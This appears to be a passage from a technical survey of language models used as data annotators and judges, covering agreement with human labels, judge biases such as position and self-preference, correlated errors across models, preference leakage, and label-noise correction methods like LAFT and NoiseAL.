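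When annotators hardly agree with each other, matching them is a modest achievement. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues, 2026) studied how speakers express opinions in TED talks. Annotators decided whether a sentence conveys a feeling (Affect), assesses a person's behaviour (Judgement) or assesses a thing (Appreciation). Twenty-four linguistics students practised for a semester, and two of them labelled each talk. An experienced researcher labelled 440 of the sentences as a reference.

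Average alpha between the students was only 0.19 to 0.23 for the three categories. Three open-weight models reached an alpha of 0.23 to 0.47 with the researcher, which was higher but, according to Imamovic and colleagues, still too low for training data. The models identified 84% to 90% of the Affect sentences but only 16% to 22% of the Judgement sentences, many of which they labelled Affect. Because the reference labels came from one person, some of these errors may be reasonable differences of interpretation.

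Results for translation vary more. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) compared four models with human raters who scored translations and marked their errors, across 44 combinations of language pair and text type. Human raters agreed with each other significantly more than with the best of the four models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, in 20 combinations, and significantly less in 8. For the other three models, human raters agreed significantly more with each other than with the model in 23 to 32 combinations. None of the four was among the strongest models of 2026, so a newer model might do better. But even the human raters rarely reached an alpha of 0.667, the usual minimum for tentative conclusions.

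Language models made a systematic error when scoring translations from English into Egyptian Arabic. About 60% of the translations were in Modern Standard Arabic instead, and the instructions told annotators to give a translation in the wrong variety a score of zero. The human raters did so and agreed closely with each other, with an alpha above 0.9. The models gave these translations high scores because the meaning was accurate, so their alpha with the human raters was negative. A student model trained on such scores would get a high reward for writing in the wrong variety. A developer who only compared the models with each other would probably have missed the error, because the models shared it.

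*Standardizing Longitudinal Chest X-ray Report Evaluation via Large Language Model Annotation* (Wang, Figueredo and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models on 1,975 sentences from 500 radiology reports, mostly against physicians' labels. The models first had to find sentences that compare a scan with an earlier one. The best model reached an F1 of 94.0%, against 82.7% for an older rule-based method.

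The models then classified the patient's condition as "improved", "worsened" or "no change". Qwen2.5-32B, which the researchers chose for labelling a much larger dataset, had an F1 of about 87% for both "improved" and "no change". For "worsened", its F1 was only 72.2%, no better than the rules. It also tended to label unclear wording "no change", so its labels could train a student model to miss a patient's decline.

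Wang, Figueredo and colleagues examined each of the 103 sentences on which Qwen disagreed with the reference labels in the first task. The model was clearly wrong in 30 cases and the reference label in 15. The other 58 involved wording that had received different labels in different reports. The human annotators could look up the patient's previous report, while the model saw only the sentence.

### When the human label is wrong

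When a human label is wrong, a model that gives the correct label is marked as wrong. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) examined 160 items from each of four datasets in which annotators decide whether a text is consistent with a source. Four models, including GPT-4, labelled every item with four prompts, and the researchers averaged the probabilities. When the result differed from the original label, two of the researchers relabelled the item without seeing either answer. They found that 6.2% to 21.2% of the original labels were wrong, depending on the dataset.

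Across the four datasets, the models disagreed with about 182 of the 640 labels, and the human experts sided with the models on about 84 of those, or 46%. Replacing every disputed label would therefore have made the data slightly worse. When the models were more than 95% confident, however, they were right in over two-thirds of disagreements, so replacing only those labels would have improved the data. The models in this study are long out of date, and the best threshold for a current model could be quite different.

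The corrections also changed the ranking of models. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 73% to 83%. A smaller model, which the researchers had fine-tuned on the datasets' own labels, fell from second to eighth place out of nine, perhaps because it had learned some of the errors in those labels.

Nahum and colleagues did not recheck the labels the models agreed with. Any mistake the models shared with the original annotators still counts as correct, so the labels' true error rates may be higher than reported and the models' accuracy lower.

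*Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) reports errors in about 42% of items in two datasets that pair English sentences with translations into formal logic. Correcting these errors raised the measured accuracy of leading models by 11 to 23 percentage points. People also overlook errors that a model can find. In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025), annotators reviewed possible factual errors that a model had spotted in summaries, and the number of confirmed errors rose from 1,627 to 2,131.

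*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) describes how all the validation images in ImageNet, a widely used image dataset, were relabelled. Language models that can process images scored 5% to 6% higher on the new labels, while conventionally trained image classifiers scored at most 1.2% higher. The classifiers may have gained less because they had learned some of the original annotators' habits, which had raised their scores on the old labels.

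If people review only the labels that a model disputes, they miss the wrong labels that the model accepts, as an agreement filter does. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* similarly warns that using agreement among models to define a good label can entrench the models' biases. Developers can estimate how many wrong labels remain by having people recheck a random sample of the undisputed ones.

### The alternative annotator test

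*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes comparing the model with each human annotator in turn, since the true labels are usually unknown. The test needs a modest sample of items labelled by the same group of people.

1. Set one person aside. On each item, measure how well this person's label matches the labels of the others, and how well the model's label matches them.
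2. Count the share of items on which the model does at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person does at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both.
3. Test whether the model's share is significantly above the person's share minus a margin ε. The margin allows the model to be slightly worse because it is cheaper.
4. Repeat this for every person. The model passes if it succeeds against at least half of them.

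Suppose the model does better than one person on 10 of 100 items, does worse on 15, and ties on the other 75. The model then does at least as well as the person on 85% of the items, and the person does at least as well as the model on 90%. With a margin of 0.2, the model has to beat 70%, which it does comfortably. With a margin of 0.1, it has to beat 80%, and on 100 items a five-point lead could easily be due to chance. The result therefore depends on how much accuracy the developer will give up for a lower price.

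Calderon and colleagues tried the test with six models on ten datasets and found that models could replace people in some cases but not in others. The test becomes unreliable when human annotators disagree a lot, a limitation Almaghout and colleagues also stress for their own results. In the extreme case where people answer a yes-or-no question by tossing coins, each person matches the others no better than an annotator that always answers "yes", so with enough items that annotator passes. Conversely, if people share a mistake, a model that labels those items correctly matches them less well and may fail as a result.

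The test also requires the same people to label every item, which is rare in crowd-sourced datasets. *AltRA-Test* (2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws a random sample of items with several human labels each, then replaces one label per item with the model's. The model passes if agreement in these mixed panels is not meaningfully lower than in the all-human ones. About 100 items are often enough. On real data, models passed in about half the setups, and the result depended most on the task. This version still rewards a model for preserving what human annotators have in common, including their shared mistakes.

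### Separating ambiguity from model error

In *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) try to estimate how many of a model's errors come from the task itself. Their method applies to ordered scales, such as grammar scores from 1 to 4. They treat an error of one level as a sign of an unclear boundary, and a larger error as a sign that the annotator misunderstood the concept.

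The method needs a reference set of labels and two new people, who label a small sample with the same instructions as the model. Suppose these people make one type of error at rate *h* and the model makes it at rate *m*. Xu and colleagues attribute

*hm*/(*h* + *m*)

of the model's errors to the task and the rest to the model. If people are one level off on 10% of items and the model on 40%, the task accounts for 8 percentage points and the model for 32.

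They tested this on four educational tasks with GPT-3.5 and GPT-5. GPT-5 made fewer errors, and nearly all of the reduction was in the part of the error attributed to the model. The part attributed to the task changed by less than one percentage point, which they take as support for the method. However, the formula alone can produce this pattern. If the model's error rate in the example falls from 40% to 30%, the task's part falls only from 8 to 7.5 points, while the model's part falls from 32 to 22.5.

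The formula also uses only the two error rates, so it would give the same split even if people and the model never erred on the same item. Nakamura and colleagues' comparison of clear and ambiguous texts is better evidence of shared difficulty because it is based on individual texts.

The distinction between small and large errors is more useful. In one task, annotators rated how far a teacher's reply builds on a student's remark. People matched the reference less often than on any other task, but they mostly missed by one level, and 200 labelled examples improved the model's accuracy substantially. In another task, annotators classified the moves that tutors make in a dialogue. People matched the reference most often on this task, but their errors were mainly large, and better prompts helped the model very little. This comparison is only suggestive, because the first scale has just three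 levels, which leaves little room for large errors.

Xu and colleagues call error that comes from the task systematic and error that comes from the model random. But a model's errors can also be systematic, as they were with the Egyptian translations.

Nakamura and colleagues suggest reporting a category's share as a range when some texts remain ambiguous. If 300 of 1,000 texts clearly belong to the category and another 100 might, its share is between 30% and 40%. This works for estimating a share, but a developer training a student model on those 100 texts still has to choose a label for each, use probabilities or leave them out.

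### Equal accuracy, different harm

A developer cannot tell from an agreement score how much a language model's labelling errors will harm the model trained on its labels. Suppose 1,000 sentences from radiology reports include 700 that describe no change, 150 that describe an improvement and 150 that describe a decline. Model A mislabels 10% of each class and spreads its errors evenly over the other two. Model B's only errors are to label 100 of the 150 declines "no change". Both models agree with the human labels on 90% of the sentences, but B mislabels two-thirds of the declines.

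| | Guide A | Guide B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Share of declines labelled correctly | 90% | 33% |

A model trained on guide A's labels can average out their errors if those errors do not depend on the wording, but one trained on guide B's labels will probably learn to label declines "no change". Kappa is only slightly lower for guide B, and many researchers would accept either value.

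Calculating accuracy for each class would reveal guide B's problem, but not errors confined to one kind of item within a class, like the posts about car stereos in the earlier example. To find such errors, a developer has to suspect that a particular feature is linked to them and check the items that have it, as auditors do when they test whether a judge favours longer answers or answers it wrote itself.

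## Audits of judge bias and of errors that models share

To test a judge for a suspected bias, an auditor changes one feature of a response while trying to keep its quality the same. For example, the auditor asks the judge to compare two answers, then adds an invented citation to the worse one and asks again. The citation doesn't improve the answer, so if the judge switches its preference to that answer, the citation is probably the reason.

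Judges also change some verdicts when they receive the same prompt twice. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) subtract the rate of these changes from the rate they measure when testing for a bias. If a judge changes 9% of its verdicts when the two answers swap places and 3% when the prompt is simply repeated, the effect of position is 6 percentage points. They also test some cues, such as a fake citation, on each answer in turn, because a fake citation may count against an answer, which harms the verdict only when that answer is the better one.

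Changing an answer's style without changing its quality can be difficult. Eight of the 15 judges in this audit were typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone lowered a typical typed decision model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. But both answers in this test were meant to be correct and complete, and the better one was only clearer and more coherent, so an angry or mournful rewrite may have removed some of its advantage.

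### Position and length

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges for position bias by showing them pairs of chatbot answers in both orders. An unbiased judge would choose the first answer half the time, so the paper measured bias as the distance from one half. It ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, which chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time. Among models released in 2026, it was 0.004 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.083 for GPT-5.4. Despite its bias, Qwen 3 8B was among the most consistent judges when the test was repeated.

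This measure can miss some effects of order. A judge that always chose the answer shown first on some pairs and the answer shown second on an equal number of others would score zero, although swapping the answers would reverse all those verdicts. *LLMAdBench* (2026) counts inconsistent verdicts directly. Eight judges compared chatbot responses containing advertising, and an average of 31.4% of their decisions were inconsistent after a swap. Lukassen and colleagues, by contrast, found that LLM judges from 2026 hardly changed their verdicts. The difference may come from the more subjective task, the option of declaring a tie, or verdicts that would also have changed if the judges had repeated the comparison without a swap.

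For training, position bias is easier to handle than the other biases because it does not depend on the response. If the developer shuffles the order, the bias acts as random error and only weakens the signal, though it can still change which response wins on a particular prompt. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) studied judges that score responses against a rubric, a list of criteria. Changing the order within the rubric changed the top-ranked response for 21% to 38% of prompts, even with the least biased judge.

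A student can learn to exploit a judge's preference for longer responses, because length is a feature of the response. This preference seems to have become much weaker. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) reports a bias rate for length of 66% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 23% for DeepSeek-R1 and 11% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In Norman and colleagues' audit, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every judge. That correlation does not control for quality, but an experiment with padded answers also suggests that the preference is weak. In *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025), padding lowered GPT-4o's average score slightly, from 9.12 to 8.78 out of 10.

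### Cited authority and the judge's own answers

Gao and colleagues also added irrelevant or incorrect references to good answers, and GPT-4o's average score fell to 3.94, the opposite of what authority bias would produce. The size of the fall is puzzling because they had kept only altered answers that a GPT-4o judge had already scored at 9 or more. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* reports authority bias rates of 28% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 11% for DeepSeek-R1 and 3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

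An expert's endorsement may sway judges more than a bad reference does. In *Chain-of-Models* (2026), nine models answered multiple-choice questions after a cue claiming that experts supported one option. DeepSeek-V3 answered only 50.5% correctly.

Self-preference needs a different kind of audit, since a judge may rank its own answers highly because they are good. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), an audit of medical answers, compares the ranks that different judges give the same answer. It subtracts the rank given by the model that wrote the answer from the average rank given by the other judges. If the other judges rank an answer third on average and the model that wrote it ranks it first, the bias is two ranks.

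However, this measure also counts mistakes unrelated to authorship. A model that has learned the wrong dose of a drug will write that dose and then approve it in anyone's answer. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore compares how often a judge prefers its own inferior answer with how often it prefers a similarly inferior answer from a model of about the same ability. If the rates are 40% and 35%, only the five-point difference counts as self-preference.

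The effects on rankings look fairly small. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found that judges were modestly less likely to rate a response unacceptable if it came from their own model family, after adjusting for each judge's strictness and each model's overall quality, but the order of the models barely changed. In *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 Preview ranked one place higher on a leaderboard that it judges than on one based on human votes. This is only one model, and other differences between the leaderboards could explain the gap.

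Judges may prefer their own outputs partly because the wording is familiar. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites studies that link this self-preference to the probability the judge assigns to a text. Whether the judge favours its own style or repeats its own mistakes, the same wrong responses keep getting high scores while the student model trains. Using a different judge helps only if it makes different mistakes.

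### Accurate models share more errors

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer on questions they both get wrong. Counting all matching answers would make any two accurate models look alike, because they agree whenever both are right.

One study used two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, one with 71 models and 14,042 questions and the other with 349 models and 12,032 questions. On the first, two models that were both wrong chose the same answer 60% of the time, against 33% for random choices among the wrong options. On the second, the figures were 42% and 13%. Errors were also correlated in a third dataset, in which 20 models rated how well résumés fitted jobs.

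When two models both answered a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often if they came from the same company, by 2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second. Accuracy made a larger difference on the first. For two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, the published regression predicts the same wrong answer on about 74% of the questions both miss, compared with 60% for two average models. So as models improve, they make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of their remaining mistakes may be common to all of them. Wrong answer keys could explain part of this trend, because accurate models that agree on the right answer would then count as sharing an error.

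Shared errors also distort evaluation when a judge's own answers serve as the answer key. For example, a judge might get 20 of 100 questions wrong and a weaker model 40, including 18 of the judge's 20. If they give the same wrong answer on 60% of those 18, the judge accepts about 11 wrong answers. It also rejects the model's right answers to the two questions that only the judge got wrong, so the model appears to be 69% accurate instead of 60%. Kim and colleagues found that judges overestimated the accuracy of models less accurate than themselves, especially related models, and underestimated the accuracy of better ones.

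Judges that work quite differently can also share errors. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared a decision model named Jev with three ordinary language-model judges on rubrics that people had also scored. On 84 of Jev's most confident errors, the other judges gave the same wrong answer in 96.0% of their verdicts, whereas independent errors would have produced about 50.3%. For a second decision model, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

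Some of these errors may be matters of opinion, since human raters disagreed on 62 of the 72 items that several people had scored. But the judges also had tendencies that the raters did not share. On a set of learners' essays, people gave one of the top two levels in 36.3% of cases, while none of the four judges, including Jev, did so in more than 4.2%.

### How many votes a panel is worth

Taking a majority vote works well for cancelling the errors of individual judges if the judges are better than chance and their errors are independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how far a panel of nine models from seven families falls short of this ideal.

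The judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The reference was the majority label of 100 people. For each pair of judges, Kohli computed the correlation between their errors and then converted the average correlation φ into a number of effective votes:

effective votes = *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)φ),

where *k* is the number of judges. With nine judges and φ = 0.391, this gives 9/4.13, or 2.18. The average of nine such votes is about as noisy as the average of two independent ones. However many judges with the same correlation join the panel, the total cannot exceed 1/φ, or about 2.6.

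The panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of the items, and its best member on 71.8%. In a simulation where the judges had the same individual error rates but voted independently, the panel reached about 94%. On two other datasets, the best judge was more accurate than the panel, at 84.2% to 77.7% and 91.2% to 88.7%. The judges were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items, and were wrong on 9.1% of those 319.

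Ambiguous sentences do not seem to explain the result. On items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel still counted for only 2.67 votes. In a separate test with pairs of chatbot responses, it counted for 1.99 votes.

More elaborate ways of combining the votes helped little. The Dawid–Skene method, a standard tool for crowd labels, estimates each annotator's error rates from patterns of agreement, assuming that errors are independent given the true label. When most judges share a mistake, the method counts their agreement as evidence that they are right and raises the estimated error rate of the judge that disagrees. On the main dataset it scored 70.7%, slightly worse than a simple majority vote. Weighting judges by their measured accuracy gave 72.2%.

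Panels are sometimes useful. *SynthAVE* (2026) checked product data with a panel of 21 combinations of model and prompt, and the panel beat every individual judge although it was worth only about 2.6 independent votes. A panel also protects a developer from picking a poor judge, since Kohli's best judge is easy to identify only after people have labelled the items. Several of his nine judges are now old, but Kim and colleagues found more shared errors among more accurate models, so there is no strong reason to expect newer panels to be more independent.

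### What a second family adds

*SynthAVE* reports an error correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families. By Kohli's formula, two judges from the same family count as 1.31 independent votes, and two from different families count as 1.49. A judge from a second family therefore adds more than a second prompt for the same model, but only about half a vote. Kohli found an even smaller difference between same-family and cross-family pairs, and his three most correlated pairs each combined judges from different families.

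Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why lower correlation may bring so little. If two models are wrong at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ and their errors have correlation ρ, the share of items on which both are wrong is

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)].

The first term would remain even if the errors were independent. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models, reading each model's verdict from its text and from a simple classifier trained on its internal activations. With one of these classifiers, the correlation was 0.36 between models in the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. The table applies these values to the earlier example of an agreement filter on a two-class task, where 20% of the given labels are wrong.

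| Second model | Both wrong | Wrong labels among those kept |
|---|---|---|
| 20% wrong, independent errors | 4.0% | 5.9% |
| 20% wrong, another family (ρ = 0.26) | 8.2% | 10.7% |
| 20% wrong, same family (ρ = 0.36) | 9.8% | 12.3% |
| 10% wrong, same family (ρ = 0.36) | 6.3% | 7.6% |

In this example, halving the second model's error rate helps more than choosing a model from another family. Family also made little difference in the measurements. Two models from the same family both accepted a false claim in 9.8% of cases, compared with 8.9% for two models from different families, and this small difference was reversed with another type of classifier.

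Using a second model family may help more against biases triggered by an irrelevant cue. In *Chain-of-Models*, adding a larger model from the same family raised accuracy under false authority from 66.5% to 74.0%, but a chain with a model from another family did better on three of the four biases tested. Disagreement between judges is also useful for choosing which items people should check. Kohli's panel was right on 90.9% of unanimous items and 63.1% of the rest.

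Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to prove, without human labels, that two models share some errors. They ask both models about a claim and its opposite, such as whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. If both models accept both claims, they share an error. The method misses cases where both models consistently choose the wrong side. On three datasets, typically 8% to 37% of the claims that two models jointly accepted were false, but contradictions alone could prove only 2% to 11% to be false.

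### Preference leakage

A judge may also favour student models trained on its own output or a related model's. Li and colleagues call this preference leakage and define three relations between the judge and the model that generates the training data. The two can be the same model, one can descend from the other through fine-tuning or training on its output, or both can belong to the same model family.

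The leakage score compares two copies of a student, one trained on responses from model *i* and the other on responses from model *j*. Models *i* and *j* both judge the two students against each other. For each student, let *own* be its win rate when the judge is the model that supplied its training responses, and *mean* its average win rate across both judges. The leakage score is the average of (*own* − *mean*)/*mean* for the two students. If each student wins 60% of comparisons with its own judge and 40% with the other, the score is (60 − 50)/50, or 20%.

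In the main experiment, students based on Mistral-7B learned from 30,000 responses by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 or Llama 3.3. The score was 23.6% for the pair GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and about zero for GPT-4o and Llama. A larger student model gave similar results. The score only compares two judges, so it cannot detect a preference that both have, and the result of about zero does not show that GPT-4o and Llama are fair judges.

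For the pair with GPT-4o and Gemini, Li and colleagues then varied the relation between generator and judge.

| Relation between data generator and judge | Average leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Generator trained on the judge's output, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Generator trained on the judge's output, new prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

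The second and third rows show that the preference can persist through an extra generation, since these students never trained directly on the judge's responses. The score also depends on how the student learns. It was 5.2% when the guide only chose between paired responses for DPO.

Much of the effect seems to come from style. The judges could not reliably recognise their own students, but a small classifier identified which of three students had written a response 82.4% of the time. In a later test, rewriting the responses to remove their style reduced the score for GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%.

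These experiments measure favouritism, not the accuracy of the students, but a related judge can also hide errors that a student has inherited. If a guide is wrong on 20% of items and both labels the training data and grades the results, a student that copies it perfectly is 80% accurate but scores 100%. A second student that corrects half of the guide's mistakes is 90% accurate but scores lower, at 90%, so the developer would choose the worse student. A judge related to the guide that makes half of the same mistakes, and no others, would still give the first student 90%.

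Using a judge from a different model family than the annotator helps only to the extent that the two make different errors, so the developer still needs some human labels. Li and colleagues adjusted a judge's scores using a held-out set, which reduced its bias towards related student models from 17.8 to 7.3 points. Telling the judge to avoid the bias did not help.

### Judges trained on older responses

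Some developers fine-tune a model specifically to judge. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, tested whether such judges stay accurate on the output of newer models. They trained nine judges, using three base models and three training methods, to choose between a right and a wrong solution to difficult mathematics problems. The training solutions came from older, weaker models. All nine judges were less accurate on solutions from newer, stronger models, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points.

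Part of that fall may occur because stronger models' mistakes are harder to spot, rather than because the judge has aged. A better test compares old and retrained judges on the same new solutions. Retraining on the newer models' solutions improved accuracy by 0.3 to 2.0 points with ordinary fine-tuning and by 4.0 to 7.6 points with methods that included DPO. On the older solutions, the retrained judges lost at most 3.3 points, and some improved. Continuing to train an old judge on new solutions gave most of the benefit for two of the three base models.

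New questions often reduced judges' accuracy more than new models did. Judges were up to 10.2 points less accurate on questions absent from their training data than on familiar questions with new solutions. A developer who tests a judge on familiar questions may therefore overestimate its accuracy in use.

A judge can also become outdated as the student improves during a single training run. Gupta and Joshi report a study of a judge that checked solutions without a reference answer. It accepted 32% of wrong solutions from a weak model and 83% of those from a much stronger one. It also rejected 49.0% of correct solutions to the hardest quarter of the problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter.

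## Experiments that add label noise and let a language model filter or relabel

Most tests of filtering and relabelling by a language model use injected noise, meaning errors that researchers add to good labels. The language model filters or relabels the corrupted data, a student model trains on the result, and the researchers measure the student's accuracy on a clean test set.

Wang and colleagues published LAFT, an early method of this kind, in November 2023. It fine-tunes BERT with guidance from a version of ChatGPT based on GPT-4.

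### One mislabelled post in LAFT

Wang and colleagues give the example of a newsgroup post about cars that is labeled "hardware". The guide receives the text of the post and the list of 20 topics. The prompt asks it to choose a topic and write down a confidence for each one. These confidences are part of the guide's written answer, not the probabilities it computes internally.

If the guide chooses "autos", which differs from the given label, LAFT puts the post in a disagreed set. Posts whose given label matches the guide's choice form the easy clean set, so this step is an agreement filter.

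Some posts in the disagreed set have correct labels that the guide got wrong, and LAFT uses confidence to look for them. It makes altered versions of each post by translating it into another language and back, or by inserting, deleting or swapping words, and averages the guide's confidences over these versions. A disagreed post counts as hard clean if the guide's highest average confidence is below 0.8 and the student's own highest confidence is below

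0.8 − *e*^(−0.7*t*),

where *t* is the number of epochs so far. This threshold is 0.30 after one epoch, 0.55 after two and 0.77 after five. Wang and colleagues expect the student to become confident on mislabelled posts sooner than on hard ones. The remaining disagreed posts count as true noisy.

The student then learns from each set with a different loss, and LAFT gives the three losses equal weight.

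- **Easy clean:** the usual loss on the label that the guide and the data share.
- **Hard clean:** the usual loss on the given label, plus an extra weight on any topic in which both models have enough confidence. The weight is the sum of their two confidences minus 1.5 times the rising threshold, or zero if that is negative.
- **True noisy:** a loss that trains the student towards the guide's average confidences over all topics. A second term reinforces the student's own predictions once they are confident enough.

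If the guide's average confidence in "autos" is 0.85, the car post counts as true noisy and the student learns mostly "autos". If the guide's confidence is only 0.60 and the student's is 0.50 after three epochs, when the threshold is 0.68, the post counts as hard clean instead. The student then trains on "hardware" with a weight of 1 and on "autos" with a weight of about 0.08. If the guide had also chosen "hardware", the post would have entered the easy clean set with its wrong label. LAFT therefore corrects the post only if the guide gets the topic right and at least one of the two models is confident.

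### Results by type of noise

The table shows test accuracy on 20 Newsgroups. The third column gives the best score among the eight rival methods that Wang and colleagues tested, none of which uses a guide. The last column gives the published scores of DyGen, which Yuan and colleagues list beside LAFT's. DyGen is another 2023 method that doesn't use a guide.

| Noise added | Plain fine-tuning | Best tested rival | LAFT | DyGen |
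|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric, 20% | 79.15 | 81.80 | 82.04 | 83.82 |
| Symmetric, 40% | 71.74 | 74.16 | 76.93 | 79.56 |
| Symmetric, 60% | 61.87 | 64.38 | 70.79 | – |
| Asymmetric, 20% | 75.34 | 81.27 | 83.70 | 83.63 |
| Asymmetric, 40% | 59.65 | 70.99 | 81.97 | 81.98 |
| Instance-dependent, 20% | 78.23 | 83.04 | 83.61 | 84.07 |
| Instance-dependent, 40% | 70.28 | 75.51 | 80.49 | 81.54 |

LAFT's largest gains came under 40% asymmetric noise, where it beat plain fine-tuning by 22 points and the best competing method tested by 11. With 20% noise, it beat the best competing method by 0.2 to 2.4 points. On AG News, a dataset with four news topics, LAFT led by 1.2 to 8.4 points.

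The last column makes these gains less impressive. DyGen, which uses no guidance from a language model, matched or beat LAFT in nearly every setting. It looks for mislabelled items by how their representations change during training, then estimates the true labels with a second model. The scores come from separate papers, so differences in how the researchers generated the noise could explain small gaps. DyGen did poorly when Yuan and colleagues tested it on film reviews with 40% symmetric noise, scoring 71.18% while three other methods without a guide scored above 84%. Still, LAFT's result on 20 Newsgroups does not show that the student needed a guide.

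At the highest noise rate, 60% symmetric noise, the given labels may even have done harm. LAFT's student was 70.79% accurate on test posts, while the guide alone was 75.34% accurate on the training posts. A student that ignores the given labels might have done just as well, since BERT reached 71.2% when Ye and colleagues trained it only on Llama-3-70B's labels for the same dataset. Wang and colleagues did not compare LAFT with such a student.

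They also tested LAFT on three datasets whose errors came from automatic labelling rules, and the gains were smaller.

| Dataset | Noise | Plain fine-tuning | Best tested rival | LAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemEval (semantic relations) | 16.00% | 70.61 | 73.41 | 73.56 |
| TREC (types of question) | 38.56% | 67.42 | 69.83 | 72.34 |
| Hausa (news topics) | 50.37% | 47.80 | 48.34 | 51.71 |

On SemEval, the guide may have been too inaccurate to help. Wang and colleagues did not report its accuracy there, but Ye and colleagues found that GPT-4o, a later model, classified only 56.5% of the test items correctly when given no examples, while 84% of the labels that LAFT was meant to improve were already correct.

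### How accurate the guide was

Wang and colleagues measured the guide's accuracy on the two datasets with injected noise, but only for 20% symmetric noise. In the table, "ideal" means the set that LAFT would have formed using the true labels, and "actual" means the set it formed.

| Guide's accuracy | 20 Newsgroups | AG News |
|---|---|---|
| All training items | 75.34% | 81.41% |
| Easy clean set | 99.46% | 99.03% |
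| True noisy set, ideal | 76.47% | 79.35% |
| True noisy set, actual | 69.44% | 76.07% |

The 99.46% figure mostly follows from the use of random noise, so it is weaker evidence for the filter than it appears. The theory section's calculation for independent errors gives 99.6% for a guide of this accuracy. On AG News, the same calculation gives 98.1%, somewhat below the measured value.

Wang and colleagues also claim that because label noise does not affect the guide, it is as accurate on the true noisy set as on the whole dataset. Results on the ideal sets roughly support this, but LAFT trains on the actual sets, where the guide was less accurate than overall by about 6 points on 20 Newsgroups and 5 points on AG News.

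The gap arises because the actual set also contains correctly labelled posts on which the guide was confident but wrong, and LAFT replaces their correct labels with wrong ones.

Even so, the confidence thresholds helped a lot. If the errors are independent, the guide and the given label disagree on about 39% of the newsgroup posts, and the guide is right on about 38% of those. The thresholds raised this share to 69% by moving many of the guide's mistakes into the hard clean set, where the student learns mainly from the given label. By the same arithmetic, about 6% of all posts still had a given label that LAFT marked as noisy and a wrong top choice from the guide.

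The claim is less certain for other kinds of noise. If the posts that are hard for annotators are also hard for the guide, the guide will be least accurate on the posts that need new labels.

### Letting small models choose what to relabel

LAFT sends every training item to the language model, while NoiseAL, the method of Yuan and colleagues, sends only the items that two small models identify as suspect. The small models are BERT and a BiLSTM, an older type of network that is not pretrained and so fits wrong labels at a different rate than BERT.

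In each epoch, NoiseAL checks whether each small model has learned an item's given label. The model's confidence in that label must exceed a running average of its highest confidence on the item. NoiseAL also applies a version of the low-loss rule, which divides the losses into a low cluster and a high one. It then forms three sets:

- The **clean set** contains items whose label both models have learned and whose loss is low.
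- The **purified set** contains items whose label both models have learned but whose loss is high. These go to the guide, GPT-3.5, for new labels.
- The **hard set** contains items whose label only one model has learned and whose loss is low.

For each item in the purified set, NoiseAL finds the five most similar items in the clean set and puts them in the prompt as examples. The guide reasons step by step and answers five times, and the majority answer becomes the new label. The small models train on these labels with a symmetric loss, which tolerates some random errors, and the cycle repeats.

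Yuan and colleagues tracked the sets on Trec, a dataset of questions in six classes, with 20% asymmetric noise. By the sixth epoch, 99% of the labels in the clean set were right. Of the 915 questions in the purified set, 133 had the right label before relabelling and 907 had it afterwards. Across the three sets, the share of wrong labels fell from about 20% to 5%, and most of the remaining errors were in the hard set, which the guide never received.

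That is surprisingly good for a guide that classified only 61.6% of the Trec test questions correctly without examples. In the third epoch, the guide labelled just 64% of the purified set correctly. The clean set was already more than 99% correctly labelled by then, so cleaner examples cannot explain the improvement. Perhaps the small models later selected questions that were easier for the guide.

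With 40% asymmetric noise, NoiseAL's student reached 95.80% on Trec, compared with 85.72% for plain BERT and 97.20% for BERT trained on true labels. Yuan and colleagues then removed one part of NoiseAL at a time.

| Version of NoiseAL | Accuracy on Trec, 40% asymmetric noise |
|---|---|
| Complete | 95.80 |
| No examples in the guide's prompt | 94.52 |
| No step-by-step reasoning | 94.64 |
| No purified set, so no guide | 79.89 |
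| No pair of small models | 72.36 |
| No rising thresholds for selection | 67.14 |

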